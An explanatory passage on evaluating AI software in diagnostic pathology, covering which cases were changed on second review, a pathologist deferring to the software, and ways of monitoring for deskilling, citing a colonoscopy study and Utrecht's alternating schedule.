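In the earlier phase, pathologists at two hospitals recorded a diagnosis before seeing the software's output. The study protocol required further review of 142 of the 386 cases because the pathologist and the software disagreed, and pathologists chose to have another 16 reviewed. The original diagnosis stood in most of these 158 cases, but 21 reports changed, five of them in ways that could have affected the patient's care.

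The published list of changes shows that the software did not always give the better answer. Nineteen of the 21 were changes of grade, and the final grade matched the software's in only nine. In two cases, the software's grade was higher than the pathologist's, but the reviewers settled on a lower one. In another, the software's grade matched the pathologist's, and the second opinion changed it anyway. Part of the benefit evidently came from asking a colleague. Reviewing a random sample of cases in which the software's and the pathologist's results matched would show how much the software added by selecting cases for review.

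Even the diagnosis recorded first was not always independent of the software. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but recorded the case as benign, expecting the software to flag the area if it needed one. The software flagged it, and the stain helped to confirm cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed with AI assistance, although the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain without the software.

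Recording disagreements in this much detail was also laborious. The researchers ended the phase early at the third hospital, after only 11 cases, because of the extra data entry and compulsory reviews. At least two of the hospitals have since adopted the software for routine use, and the researchers call for continuous monitoring and clinical audit. In the United States, a College of American Pathologists committee is preparing a guide to monitoring as well as validation. According to CAP Today's *Working out AI validation and implementation*, laboratories must already fully validate a tool themselves, even if the FDA has authorised it.

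Monitoring disagreements would not reveal whether pathologists are getting worse at reading without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss in only one medical study, on colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences in patients or season could explain some or all of the fall.

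A laboratory could look for a similar effect by continuing Utrecht's alternating schedule after a trial ends. Pathologists would regularly read without the algorithm, and the antibody stain would show what they had missed. But Utrecht had only 14 micrometastases in its unassisted periods, or a little over 20 a year, so several laboratories would have to pool their results to detect anything but a steep decline.
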